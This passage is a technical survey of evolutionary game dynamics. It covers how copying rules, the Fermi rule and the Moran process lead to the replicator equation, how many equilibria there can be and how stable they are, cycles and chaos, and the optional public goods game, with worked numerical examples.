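An earlier derivation by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, differs in two ways. Individuals interact with a representative sample of the population before they compare, so everyone who uses strategy i has the payoff f_i. The focal individual, a j-user, then adopts the strategy i of its model with probability

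1/2 + (δ/2)(f_i − f_j)/Δ,

which means that it sometimes copies a model who is doing worse. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the selection strength. At δ = 0 payoffs have no influence and every decision is a coin toss. When users of i and j meet, the coin tosses move as many individuals one way as the other, and only the term δ(f_i − f_j)/Δ is left. The result is again the replicator equation, with δ/Δ as its speed. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* extends this derivation from two strategies to any number.

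Fontanari considers both assumptions unnecessarily restrictive, since people mostly imitate those who are more successful and may compare results after a single game. In some games, comparing single-game scores instead of averages has a visible effect. Fontanari mentions a majority-vote game in which everyone has the same average payoff but scores differ from one game to the next. If individuals copied only those with higher averages, nobody would switch. With single-game scores they keep switching, although in an infinite population the switches in the two directions cancel.

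The two derivations agree because both rules are linear in the payoff difference, and the average payoff difference equals the difference between the average payoffs. For the same reason, Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, find that the number of games each individual plays before comparing payoffs does not matter in an infinite population. Playing fewer games makes individual payoffs more variable but does not change their mean.

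The replicator equation can arise even when individuals use even less information. Izquierdo and colleagues show that it also results if the focal individual looks only at how far the model's score exceeds the minimum, or only at how far its own score falls short of the maximum. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, describe a person who copies a random member of the population whenever the current strategy's payoff is below some aspiration level. This person doesn't need to know the rules of the game or anyone else's payoff. Such copying also leads to the replicator equation if aspiration levels are spread evenly over a fixed range that covers all possible payoffs.

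However, all of these derivations assume that the two individuals who compare payoffs have not just played each other. Hauert and Miękisz worked out what happens if they always have. In the hawk-dove game, a hawk that competes with a dove has then just taken 4 from that dove, and if each individual plays k opponents, the equilibrium share of hawks rises from 2/3 to

2/3 + 4/(3(k − 1)).

With nine opponents each, hawks make up 83 per cent of the population instead of 67, and with five or fewer the doves disappear. The effect fades as the number of opponents, k, grows. In a large well-mixed population, two competitors have rarely played each other, but on a network they are usually neighbours who do. This is one reason why results on networks depend on details such as whether an individual dies before or after its replacement is born.

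### The Fermi rule and selection strength

Many simulations use a rule that is not linear. Under the Fermi rule, which borrows its formula from statistical physics, a j-user copies an i-user with probability

1/(1 + e^(−δ(f_i − f_j))).

The probability is 50 per cent when δ(f_i − f_j) is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 95 per cent when it is 3. The selection strength δ can now be any positive number. When δ is near zero, copying is almost random, and when it is very large, the player nearly always ends up with the better of the two strategies.

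The net movement from j to i is the probability that a j-user copies an i-user minus the probability of the reverse. With z = δ(f_i − f_j), this is

1/(1 + e^(−z)) − 1/(1 + e^z) = tanh(z/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Adding up the encounters with every other strategy gives

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j tanh(δ(f_i − f_j)/2).

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) derived the two-strategy version in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. For small z, tanh(z/2) is close to z/2, so under weak selection the right-hand side becomes (δ/2) x_i(f_i − f̄), which is the replicator equation at a slower speed. The approximation is still good at z = 1, where tanh(z/2) is about 0.46 and z/2 is 0.5.

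The Fermi equation always moves the population in the same direction as the replicator equation when there are two strategies, but not always when there are three. Suppose that three strategies earn 10, 4 and 3 and have shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The average payoff is 4.8, so the middle strategy loses share under the replicator equation. Under the Fermi rule with δ = 2 it gains share, because the tanh function is hardly larger for its payoff gap of 6 with the top strategy than for its gap of 1 with the bottom one, and twice as many individuals play the bottom strategy as the top one. With δ = 0.1 it loses share, as under the replicator equation.

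The two equations still have the same resting states, because in both the strategy with the highest payoff gains share unless all the strategies present earn the same. Near a resting state the payoffs of those strategies are nearly equal, and tanh is almost linear for small payoff differences, so the states also have the same stability apart from borderline cases. The path through the simplex can differ, so a population with the same starting point can reach different equilibria under the two equations.

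A value of δ means little without the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling δ. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco add up each individual's payoffs over all opponents instead of averaging them. In their example with 20 individuals, each plays 19 games, so their δ of 0.1 corresponds to 1.9 in a model that uses averages.

### Births and deaths

The Moran process, from population genetics, involves no copying. At each step one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. The chance of reproducing is proportional to fitness, which is 1 − δ + δf_i for a user of strategy i, so that δ again measures how much the game matters. The parent uses strategy i with probability x_i times that strategy's fitness divided by average fitness, and the individual that dies uses it with probability x_i. Traulsen and colleagues take the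 difference and let N go to infinity, which gives

dx_i/dt = δx_i(f_i − f̄)/(1 − δ + δf̄).

The denominator is the population's average fitness, which is the same for every strategy, so it changes how fast the population moves but not its path or its equilibria. Adding a constant to all payoffs affects the speed, unlike in the standard equation.

Traulsen and colleagues simulated 200 individuals playing a game in which defectors always earn 0.5 more than cooperators. Starting from 10 per cent defectors, the ratio of defectors to cooperators should grow at a constant rate of 0.3 under their copying rule. Under the Moran process, the rate should start at 0.47 and approach 0.82, because the average payoff falls as defection spreads. The simulations matched both predictions.

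The difference in speed can change the outcome when two populations evolve together, because each has its own average. Traulsen and colleagues examine a game between males, who may be faithful or not, and females, who may insist on a long courtship or not. The standard equation predicts endless cycles, while the version with average fitness in the denominator predicts a spiral into a stable mixture. In finite populations, copying led to an outward spiral at every size, while the Moran process spiralled outward in small populations and inward in large ones.

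### Always copying the better, and best replies

Suppose that the focal individual always copies a model with a higher average payoff, however small the difference. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call this rule "imitate the better", and it is also the limit of the Fermi rule for very large δ. A strategy then gains users from everybody who earns less and loses them to everybody who earns more:

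dx_i/dt = x_i(share of the population earning less − share earning more).

In the pool punishment game with shares of 0.5 for contributors, 0.3 for free-riders and 0.2 for punishers, contributors earn the most and punishers the least. Their shares change at rates of +0.25, −0.09 and −0.16 respectively. Punishers lose share less than twice as fast as free-riders, whereas under the replicator equation they lose it four times as fast, because that equation takes into account how far behind their payoff is.

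Under the best-reply rule, an individual who reconsiders adopts the strategy with the highest average payoff in the current population. If strategy i is the single best one, its share x_i grows at the rate 1 − x_i, and the share x_j of every other strategy shrinks at the rate x_j. The growth rate lacks the factor x_i that slows the spread of rare strategies under copying, so hawks would appear at once in a population of doves.

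### Why the order of averaging matters

Whether individuals compare average payoffs or single scores makes no difference under a linear copying rule, but it can determine which strategy wins under any other rule. Suppose that strategy A always earns 1, while B earns 6 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, for a higher average of 1.2. When an A-user and a B-user compare single scores, B is ahead by 5 a fifth of the time and A is ahead by 1 the other four-fifths. A rule of always copying the higher scorer therefore favours A, even though B earns more on average.

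Under proportional copying, with Δ = 5, an A-user switches to B with probability 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a B-user switches to A with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. B spreads. If people always copy a higher scorer, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and A spreads. The size of B's rare success no longer counts, only its rarity. This table gives the strategy that spreads and the difference between the two switching probabilities:

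| Copying rule | After one game each | From average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the difference | B, by 0.04 | B, by 0.04 |
| Fermi, δ = 0.1 | B, by 0.009 | B, by 0.010 |
| Fermi, δ = 1 | A, by 0.17 | B, by 0.10 |
| Always copy the better | A, by 0.60 | B, by 1.00 |

With single scores, the Fermi rule switches from favouring B to favouring A at a δ of about 0.37. The scores that individuals compare differ by as much as 5, although the averages differ by only 0.2. The replicator equation is therefore a good approximation only if δ times the differences between single scores is small. It is not enough for selection to look very weak by the averages, as it does at the switch, where δ times their difference is only 0.07.

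Playing more games before each comparison brings the result closer to the one for average payoffs, but not steadily. If everyone plays four games and always copies a higher total, B is ahead in 59 per cent of comparisons. With seven games, A is ahead in 58 per cent, because B now needs two successes instead of one. With a hundred games, B is ahead in about 80 per cent.

Izquierdo and colleagues compare such rules in a coordination game, where two A-players earn 1 each, two B-players earn 2 each, and players who fail to match earn nothing. Their equations imply that B takes over if its initial share exceeds these values:

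| Rule | After one game | From average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in proportion to the difference | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always copy the better | 0.38 | 1/3 |
| Consider a random other strategy, and switch in proportion to the difference | 0 | 1/3 |
| Choose the best strategy | 0 | 1/3 |

In the last row, "after one game" means that an individual tries each strategy once, against a new opponent each time, and keeps the one that scored higher. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 1,000 individuals, 30 per cent of whom started with B. The population moved towards B under this rule but towards A under the exact best-reply rule.

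The third row shows that proportional switching alone does not produce the replicator equation. Under copying, A-users look at B-users as often as B-users look at A-users, so the two brackets in the derivation combine into a simple difference. If individuals instead pick an alternative from a list, they consider B just as often when it is rare as when it is common, and the brackets no longer combine.

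An equation for single scores has to average the switching probability itself, over the co-players of both individuals. Write κ for the composition of one player's co-players, κ′ for the other's, and P(κ) and P(κ′) for their multinomial probabilities. Under the Fermi rule,

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j Σ_κ Σ_κ′ P(κ)P(κ′) tanh(δ(a_i(κ) − a_j(κ′))/2).

This equation has the sums outside the tanh function, not inside it as in the equation with average payoffs. Hauert and Miękisz set up a double sum of this kind for two strategies, with a linear rule and competitors who have also played each other. Their double sum reduces to average payoffs because the rule is linear, but in general it does not. In the pool punishment game, the double sum has 15 × 15 = 225 terms for each pair of strategies.

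The effect also occurs in the punishment game, so it is not limited to lotteries like strategy B. With average payoffs, contributors do better than free-riders once punishers make up 10 per cent of the population. If everyone instead compares the result from one group and always copies a higher scorer, and 30 per cent are free-riders, contributors win most of their comparisons with free-riders once punishers reach about 7 per cent. Even with no punishers, a free-rider outscores a contributor only 65 per cent of the time, because the contributor may have been in a better group, so a fairly small risk of a fine is enough to bring that figure below half.

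Random variation in payoffs may often act like a change in selection strength, as Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco suggest. But this does not explain cases like A and B, where no positive δ in the average-payoff equation reproduces the spread of A.

How much the order matters depends on the model. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas (2026)* uses the Fermi rule with summed payoffs and reports essentially no change in outcome as the number of co-players each individual chooses rises from 1 to 100. On networks, *Games on graphs (2013)* finds clearly different levels of cooperation with single-game and average payoffs across 80 simulated set-ups, with cooperation generally higher for single games.

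### How closely a finite population follows the equation

All of these equations describe the limit of an infinite population. For a finite one, Benaïm and Weibull prove a bound on the error. Fix a time span T and a tolerance ε, and start the population and the equation at the same shares. If N is large enough, the probability that any share strays from its predicted value by more than ε at any moment up to T is at most a constant times

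e^(−ε²cN).

The probability falls exponentially as the population grows. The result holds for any rule whose switching rates vary smoothly enough with the shares. It doesn't cover exact best replies, because a tiny change in the shares can change which strategy is best and make the rates jump, but it does cover a smoothed version.

The number c depends on T. In Benaïm and Weibull's proof, it shrinks roughly as e^(−2LT)/T, where L measures how sensitive the rates are to the shares, so a longer forecast needs a much larger population. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (Kara and Martins, 2023) gives a simpler proof, in which the variance of the shares is at most of order 1/N, again with a factor that grows over time. Typical deviations are therefore at most of order 1/√N.

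Under the copying rule of Traulsen and colleagues, chance alone shifts a share x by about √(x(1 − x)/N) in one unit of time. At x = 0.5, that is 5 percentage points in a population of 100 and half a point in one of 10,000. Rules with the same limiting equation can produce random fluctuations of different sizes. In the hawk-dove example, fewer individuals switch under Fontanari's rule because it has no coin tosses, so the variance is little more than half that under the rule of Traulsen and colleagues with δ = 1.

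Weak selection makes the Fermi rule agree with the replicator equation, but it also gives random fluctuations more time to change the outcome. Consider a public goods game with c = 1, r = 3 and G = 6, played by 50 contributors and 50 free-riders who copy one another by the Fermi rule. The replicator equation predicts that contributors die out. According to a formula in Traulsen and Hauert's review, the probability that they take over is practically zero for δ = 1, 7 per cent for δ = 0.1 and 43 per cent for δ = 0.01. With 1,000 individuals and δ = 0.01, it is about 8 per cent. For the replicator equation to be a good approximation, selection has to be weak enough to make the rule nearly linear, while Nδ stays large.

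Even a large population does not follow the equation forever. Benaïm and Weibull note that if individuals only copy strategies in use and every strategy can lose users, a finite population is certain to end with a single strategy. The hawk-dove mixture, which is stable under the equation, must eventually give way to all hawks or all doves. But they show that a large population stays near a stable state for a time that grows exponentially with N. For the hawk-dove game under the rule of Traulsen and colleagues, with δ = 1 and Δ = 4, increasing the population from 100 to 200 multiplies the expected time until one strategy takes over by several thousand. Chance can eliminate strategies much sooner in games where they beat one another in a cycle.

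In the coordination game, a population with exactly one third B-players stays there under the replicator equation, but the slightest disturbance sends it towards all A or all B. A finite population will eventually leave that point in a random direction. The theorem still holds, because over any fixed time span a sufficiently large population will remain close to one third. A population that starts with just over one third B-players may fall below that threshold by chance and end up all A, although the equation predicts all B.

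## How many equilibria can there be, and which are stable?

With two strategies, the replicator equation describes a population moving along a line. The equilibria are the two ends and any interior point where both strategies earn the same payoff. The hawk-dove game has one interior equilibrium, the ordinary public goods game has none, and games played in larger groups can have several. With more than two strategies, the population may never settle at an equilibrium.

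### Gains from switching

If j of a player's k co-players use strategy A and the rest use B, the player's gain from switching from B to A, d_j, is the payoff from A minus the payoff from B. The values d_0, …, d_k form the gain sequence. In the ordinary public goods game they are all equal.

Let x be the share of A. Averaging the gains over randomly drawn co-players gives

g(x) = Σ_j (k choose j) x^j (1 − x)^(k−j) d_j,

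and the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x). A polynomial written in this way is called a Bernstein polynomial, and its coefficients, here the gains, reveal a lot about its shape. At the ends of the line, g(0) = d_0 and g(1) = d_k. If the gains increase with j, then g increases with x.

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) shows that the signs of the gains, listed in order without zeros, limit the number of interior equilibria. There are either as many interior equilibria as sign changes, or fewer by an even number.

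The rule follows from Descartes' rule of signs for ordinary polynomials. Dividing g(x) by (1 − x)^k and writing y for x/(1 − x) gives the polynomial Σ_j (k choose j) d_j y^j. The binomial coefficients are positive, so the polynomial's coefficients have the same signs as the gains d_j. By Descartes' rule, it has at most as many positive roots as the gains have sign changes, and each positive y corresponds to one x between 0 and 1.

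The signs also settle stability at the ends of the line. A population without A is stable if the first non-zero gain is negative, and a population of only A is stable if the last non-zero gain is positive. An interior equilibrium is stable if g changes from positive to negative there, since A then gains share below the equilibrium and loses it above. These are the possible outcomes with up to two sign changes:

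| Signs of the gains | Interior equilibria | What happens to A |
|---|---|---|
| − | None | Disappears |
| + | None | Takes over |
| +, − | One, stable | Coexists with B |
| −, + | One, unstable | Takes over if it starts above the equilibrium, otherwise disappears |
| −, +, − | Two or none | Disappears, or persists in a mixture if it starts common enough |
| +, −, + | Two or none | Takes over, or stays in a mixture if it starts rare enough |

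A pairwise game has only two gains, d_0 and d_1, so only the first four outcomes are possible. In the last two rows, g can also touch zero without crossing it. The game then has a single interior equilibrium, which attracts the population from one side and repels it on the other.

Peña and colleagues apply the rule to a public goods game in which each contribution is worth w times as much as the one before. With a cost of 1, the gain is d_j = (r/G)w^j − 1. If w is above 1, the gains increase with j and can change sign only from negative to positive. For G = 5, r = 3 and w = 1.5, they run from −0.4 to 2.04, and the average gain is 0.6(1 + 0.5x)^4 − 1. Contributors take over if they start as more than 27 per cent of the population.

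### A threshold game

Suppose that five players each receive a benefit b if at least three of them contribute. Contributing costs c, whether or not the group succeeds. A player's contribution makes a difference only if exactly two of the four co-players contribute, so the gains are −c, −c, b − c, −c and −c. Two of the four co-players contribute with probability 6x²(1 − x)², which gives

g(x) = 6b x²(1 − x)² − c.

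If c is less than b, the signs change twice, so there are two interior equilibria or none, except in the borderline case. The largest value of g determines which. The probability of exactly two contributing co-players is highest at x = 1/2, where it is 0.375, so two interior equilibria exist only if c/b is below 0.375. When c/b is between 0.375 and 1, a player whose contribution completes the group still gains from it, but such groups are too rare to keep contributors from dying out.

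At c/b = 0.2, the equilibria satisfy x(1 − x) = √(0.2/6), or about 0.183. The solutions are x = 0.24, which is unstable, and x = 0.76, which is stable. If fewer than 24 per cent of the population contribute at first, contributions disappear. If more do, the population moves to 76 per cent contributors, and 91 per cent of groups then reach the threshold.

If the threshold is one contributor, the signs are + and then −, and with the same costs the population settles at 33 per cent contributors. If the threshold is all five, the signs are − and then +, and contributors take over completely if they start above 67 per cent.

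The outcome also changes if contributors get a refund when the group fails, a version from economics that Peña and colleagues discuss. With a threshold of three, the gains become 0, 0, b − c, −c and −c. They change sign only once, so there is a single interior equilibrium, and it is stable. At c/b = 0.2 it lies at 77 per cent, hardly higher than before, but the population can now reach it from any positive starting share of contributors.

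### More strategies

At an interior equilibrium with n strategies, f_1 = f_2 = … = f_n. This gives n − 1 equations, and the requirement that the shares sum to one gives another. In a pairwise game all n equations are linear, so if two different mixtures satisfy them, every mixture on the straight line through the two does as well. An interior equilibrium with no others immediately around it must therefore be the only one in the interior.

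Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, give a test for whether a pairwise game has such an equilibrium. The test uses a square table, made by subtracting each row of the payoff table from the one above it and adding a final row of ones. Each entry in the last row has a cofactor, the signed determinant of what remains after deleting that entry's row and column. The equilibrium exists if these cofactors are all nonzero and have the same sign. Each strategy's share is then its cofactor divided by the sum of the cofactors.

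In larger groups, the average payoffs are polynomials of degree k. Gokhale and Traulsen prove that a game with n strategies has at most k^(n−1) isolated interior equilibria. With two strategies, this maximum is k, and at most half of the equilibria, rounded up, are stable because stable and unstable equilibria alternate along the line.

With three strategies, the conditions f_1 = f_3 and f_2 = f_3 each describe a curve in the triangle, and an interior equilibrium is a point where the two curves cross. In a pairwise game the curves are straight lines, which cross at most once unless they coincide. With four players they are cubic curves, which can cross up to nine times, and Gokhale and Traulsen found a game with nine crossings.

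Three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* offer a possible example. One produces a toxin, one is resistant to it, and one is sensitive but reproduces faster than the resistant strain. Biologists have modelled their competition as a pairwise game, which allows at most one isolated equilibrium containing all three strains. If the bacteria interact in larger groups, several such equilibria might be possible.

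### What random games suggest

The upper bound is little guide to how many equilibria to expect. Gokhale and Traulsen therefore drew every payoff at random from a uniform distribution and counted the interior equilibria, averaging over 100 million games. With four players and three strategies, about 24 per cent of games had two or more. The maximum of nine was very rare, and in general the maximum becomes less likely as the number of players or strategies grows.

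In pairwise games with random payoffs, the probability of having any interior equilibrium falls roughly exponentially with the number of strategies, n. If the payoffs are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, the probability is 1/2^(n−1). Reversing the payoff differences in one column of the table leaves their distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of that strategy's solution relative to the others. All 2^n combinations of signs are therefore equally likely, and only two of them, all positive and all negative, give positive shares after dividing by the sum. With ten strategies, the probability is 1 in 512.

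With two strategies, if each gain is independently as likely to be positive as negative, any two neighbouring gains differ in sign with probability 1/2. Duong, Tran and Han (2018) combine this with the sign-change rule in *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria* to bound the probability of each possible number of interior equilibria. A five-player game has the maximum of four with probability at most 1/16, since all four neighbouring pairs must differ in sign. A three-player game has exactly one interior equilibrium with probability 1/2.

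For large groups with independent, normally distributed payoffs, the average number of interior equilibria is about √(k/2), where k is the number of co-players (Duong and Han, 2024, *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices*). With 100 co-players, this is about seven out of a possible 100. If payoffs also depend on the order of the players, each gain is an average over many arrangements, and the average number of equilibria is exactly √k/2, or five for 100 co-players.

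These figures are a baseline for a modeller who knows nothing about the payoffs. Payoffs in real interactions usually have more structure than random numbers. Most of the group games that Peña and colleagues found in the literature have at most two sign changes, whatever the group size, and therefore at most two interior equilibria.

### How to test stability

With two strategies, the slope of g at an equilibrium usually shows whether the equilibrium is stable. With more strategies, a small disturbance can shrink in one direction and grow in another. The standard test uses the Jacobian matrix, which lists how each share's rate of change responds to a small change in every share.

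Only n − 1 of the shares can vary independently, so the last one should be eliminated first. With three strategies, write P for f_1 − f_3 and Q for f_2 − f_3, and replace x_3 by 1 − x_1 − x_2. The replicator equations become

dx_1/dt = x_1[(1 − x_1)P − x_2 Q]

dx_2/dt = x_2[(1 − x_2)Q − x_1 P].

*Public information sharing during public health emergencies* uses the same reduction for a model in which people share credible information, share opportunistically or stay silent.

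Both P and Q are zero at an interior equilibrium, so only their derivatives matter. Writing P_1 for the derivative of P with respect to x_1, and so on, the four entries of the Jacobian are

J_11 = x_1[(1 − x_1)P_1 − x_2 Q_1], J_12 = x_1[(1 − x_1)P_2 − x_2 Q_2]

J_21 = x_2[(1 − x_2)Q_1 − x_1 P_1], J_22 = x_2[(1 − x_2)Q_2 − x_1 P_2].

These formulas hold for groups of any size. The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix has a negative real part. For a two-by-two matrix, this means that the sum J_11 + J_22 is negative and the determinant J_11 J_22 − J_12 J_21 is positive. If an eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable. If the largest real part is zero, the eigenvalues alone do not determine whether the equilibrium is stable.

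Chen and colleagues discuss a pairwise game with these payoffs:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 earns | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 earns | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When each strategy has a third of the population, all three earn 2/3. Eliminating x_3 gives P = 5x_1 + 7x_2 − 4 and Q = −7x_1 − 8x_2 + 5. The Jacobian entries are 17/9, 22/9, −19/9 and −23/9. The sum J_11 + J_22 is −2/3 and the determinant is 1/3, so the equilibrium is stable. The population spirals towards it because the eigenvalues, −0.33 ± 0.47i, have imaginary parts.

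If an equilibrium lacks some strategies, its stability also depends on whether they would spread if introduced. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that each missing strategy i adds an eigenvalue f_i − f̄, its growth rate when rare. In a population that uses only strategy 1, the other two strategies have growth rates of −3 and −1, so this equilibrium is also stable. The starting shares determine whether the population ends up using only strategy 1 or the equal mixture.

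Pairwise games also have a test for whether an interior equilibrium attracts every population that contains all the strategies. Let z_i be the change in strategy i's share under some shift in the population, so that the z_i sum to zero. If Σ z_i a_ij z_j is negative for every possible shift, where a_ij is what i earns against j, the equilibrium is evolutionarily stable and attracts all these populations. If the sum is always positive, every population except the one at equilibrium moves towards the boundary. Chen and colleagues express this condition as a matrix test. In their example, the sum is 5 for a shift from strategy 3 to strategy 1 and −8 for a shift from 3 to 2. Because the signs differ, the test can't determine local stability, and the Jacobian is needed.

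### Cycles

A population with two strategies cannot cycle under the replicator equation. To return to an earlier mixture, it would have to pass through some point on the line of possible mixtures in both directions, but the equation allows only one direction at each point. If shares change in discrete steps, they can jump over an equilibrium and back. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (2011) reports that even chaos is then possible with two strategies.

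The simplest cycle with three strategies occurs in the game of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that a win earns a, a loss earns −1 and a tie earns 0. The equal mixture is always an equilibrium. To see whether the population approaches it, follow the product x_1x_2x_3, which is largest at that mixture and zero on the boundary. Its per-capita growth rate is f_1 + f_2 + f_3 − 3f̄, which works out as

(a − 1)[1 − 3(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1)].

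The square bracket is zero at the equal mixture and positive everywhere else. If a > 1, the product grows and the population spirals into the equilibrium. If a = 1, the product stays constant and the population circles the equilibrium forever, on a path that depends on where it started. If a < 1, the population spirals outwards.

When the three wins and three losses have different sizes, stability depends on whether the product of the gains from winning is larger than the product of the losses. Hofbauer and Sigmund state this as a condition on the determinant of the payoff matrix.

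The outward spiral approaches a heteroclinic cycle, which here is a loop of paths joining the three corners of the triangle, each of them a resting state. The population stays close to all rock for a while, then changes quickly to nearly all paper, and later to nearly all scissors. Each stay is about 1/a times as long as the one before (1.8 times for a = 0.55), because the strategy that will take over next has had longer to become rare. The population moves away from the equal mixture even though that mixture is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

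A limit cycle is a closed path with no other closed paths immediately around it. A stable limit cycle attracts nearby populations. Limit cycles do not occur when a = 1, because every starting point then lies on a closed path. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) cites a theorem that rules out limit cycles in every pairwise game with three strategies, although adding mutation can create them.

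Larger groups can produce limit cycles without mutation, because the payoff from a win can then depend on the mix of strategies. For example, let this payoff be a = 1.2 − 10x_1x_2x_3, which is larger when one strategy is scarce. The growth-rate formula still applies, so the product x_1x_2x_3 rises when it is below 0.02 and falls when it is above. Any population with all three strategies therefore approaches the closed curve on which the product is 0.02, unless it starts at the equal mixture. These payoffs contain products of up to four shares, so a game with four co-players can generate them.

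### Four strategies and chaos

Zeeman and Bomze classified every way a pairwise game with three strategies can behave. Hofbauer and Sigmund count 33 types, leaving aside borderline cases, or 19 if a type and its time-reversed version count as one. They consider a complete classification for four strategies out of reach. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that limit cycles first become possible in pairwise games with four strategies, and that simulations also suggest chaos.

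Chaos means that two populations with almost identical strategy shares move apart exponentially fast, until their states are no more alike than two states chosen at different times. It cannot occur with three strategies, whatever the size of the groups. Paths never cross, so on a flat triangle they can only lead, in the long run, to equilibria, closed paths or loops between equilibria. With four strategies, the population moves through a solid tetrahedron, where paths can pass over and under one another.

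*Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium* (Skyrms, 1993) gives numerical evidence for a strange attractor in a pairwise game with four strategies, meaning a set of states that attracts nearby populations and on which almost every path is chaotic. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that dividing each share by that of the last strategy turns a pairwise game with n strategies into the Lotka-Volterra equations for n − 1 species, a standard ecological model of competition and predation. The two models have the same paths, so a game with four strategies can produce any behaviour that the Lotka-Volterra equations produce for three species, including chaos.

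Hofbauer and Sigmund show that in a pairwise game, if every strategy's share eventually stays above some fixed minimum, there is exactly one interior equilibrium and the average shares over time approach it. No strategy can then grow or shrink forever, so each one's payoff, averaged over time, must equal the population's. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, the average shares must make all payoffs equal. Skyrms's conclusion that equilibrium is not the central concept for explaining evolution under these dynamics is therefore only partly right for pairwise games, since the equilibrium can predict long-run averages even when it doesn't predict the shares at a given moment. The argument fails when payoffs are not linear, as is generally the case in larger groups, and for the heteroclinic cycle, where shares come ever closer to zero.

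*On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026) shows that four strategies coexist in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only if the payoff table has a determinant of zero and some of the strategies beat one another in a cycle. A slight change in one payoff usually makes the determinant non-zero, which ends the coexistence. When the four strategies do coexist, each population stays on the curve where two fixed surfaces meet, which rules out chaos.

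Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026) extend evolutionary stability from a fixed mixture to a repeating cycle in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*. Their condition requires residents to earn more than rare mutants on average over a full cycle. They show that a cycle that meets this condition is stable, but the condition is not necessary for stability. In one of their examples, a limit cycle attracts nearby populations without meeting it.

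### Several populations

Some games are played between populations with separate sets of strategies, such as buyers and sellers. Each population then has its own replicator equation. If each has two strategies, the state space is a square for two populations and a cube for three.

In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) simulated a million games of each kind. Individuals interacted in pairs, within and between populations, and the payoffs were drawn independently from a normal distribution.

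| Share of random games with | Two populations | Three populations |
|---|---|---|
| An equilibrium where every population uses both strategies | 21.6% | 9.2% |
| A stable equilibrium of that kind | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Exactly one stable equilibrium of any kind | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Two or more stable equilibria | 34.6% | 41.4% |
| No stable equilibrium | 0.7% | 1.3% |

With a third population, a fully mixed equilibrium is less common, but the outcome is more likely to depend on the starting shares. In one game without a stable equilibrium, the population approached a heteroclinic cycle along the edges of the square.

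The percentages depend on what the modeller draws at random. When Song and colleagues drew the coefficients of the replicator equations directly, instead of calculating them from random payoffs, the first figure for two populations fell from 21.6 to 8.3 per cent. Coefficients that share payoffs are correlated, and drawing the coefficients independently removes that correlation.

Who interacts with whom also affects stability. If individuals meet only members of the other population, a fully mixed equilibrium exists in a quarter of random games but is never an attractor. Each population's payoff difference depends only on the other population's share, so both diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero. The eigenvalues then sum to zero and cannot both have negative real parts. For example, the courtship game between males and females cycles endlessly under the standard equation. If individuals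 meet only members of their own population, a fully mixed equilibrium is equally common, but a quarter of these equilibria are stable.

*Persistent Strange attractors in 3D Polymatrix Replicators* (2021) uses theory and simulation to show that three populations with two strategies each can also behave chaotically. Three shares that vary independently are enough for chaos, so no single population needs four strategies.

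## What happens when players may contribute, free-ride or stay out?

In the ordinary public goods game, everyone invited has to play. If r is below the group size G, contributors die out and everybody ends up with nothing. *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) adds the option of staying out. Contributors and free-riders accept every invitation, while loners always decline and earn a fixed payoff σ that does not depend on anyone else. An earlier version, *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001), illustrates the choice with Rousseau's hunters, who can join a stag hunt or catch a hare on their own.

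Staying out earns a payoff σ that is positive but smaller than c(r − 1), so it is better than joining a group of free-riders and worse than joining a group of contributors. A participant who finds nobody else willing to play also earns σ.

Let x, y and z be the shares of contributors, free-riders and loners, and let P_C, P_D and P_L be their average payoffs. The share of contributors among the participants is f = x/(x + y).

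### Averaging in two stages

Loners make the number of participants random. Of the G people invited, S take part and share the pool among them. Calculating expected payoffs for a fixed S and then averaging over S is quicker than summing over all the compositions of co-players.

In a game with S participants, a free-rider has S − 1 fellow participants, and each of them contributes with probability f. Together they pay in cf(S − 1) on average. The free-rider receives r times that amount divided by S, or

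rcf(1 − 1/S).

The second stage needs the average of 1/S. Each of the k = G − 1 co-players takes part with probability 1 − z, so a participant finds S − 1 others with probability (k choose S − 1)(1 − z)^(S−1) z^(G−S). Because (k choose S − 1)/S equals (G choose S)/G, the sum becomes an ordinary binomial sum for G players with one term missing, and the average of 1/S is (1 − z^G)/(G(1 − z)). With probability z^(G−1) the player is alone and earns σ. Altogether,

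P_D = σz^(G−1) + rcf[1 − (1 − z^G)/(G(1 − z))].

With S participants instead of G, contributing has a net cost of c(1 − r/S), or zero if there is no game. Averaging this cost over S gives

P_D − P_C = cF(z), with F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(G−1) − (r/G)(1 − z^G)/(1 − z).

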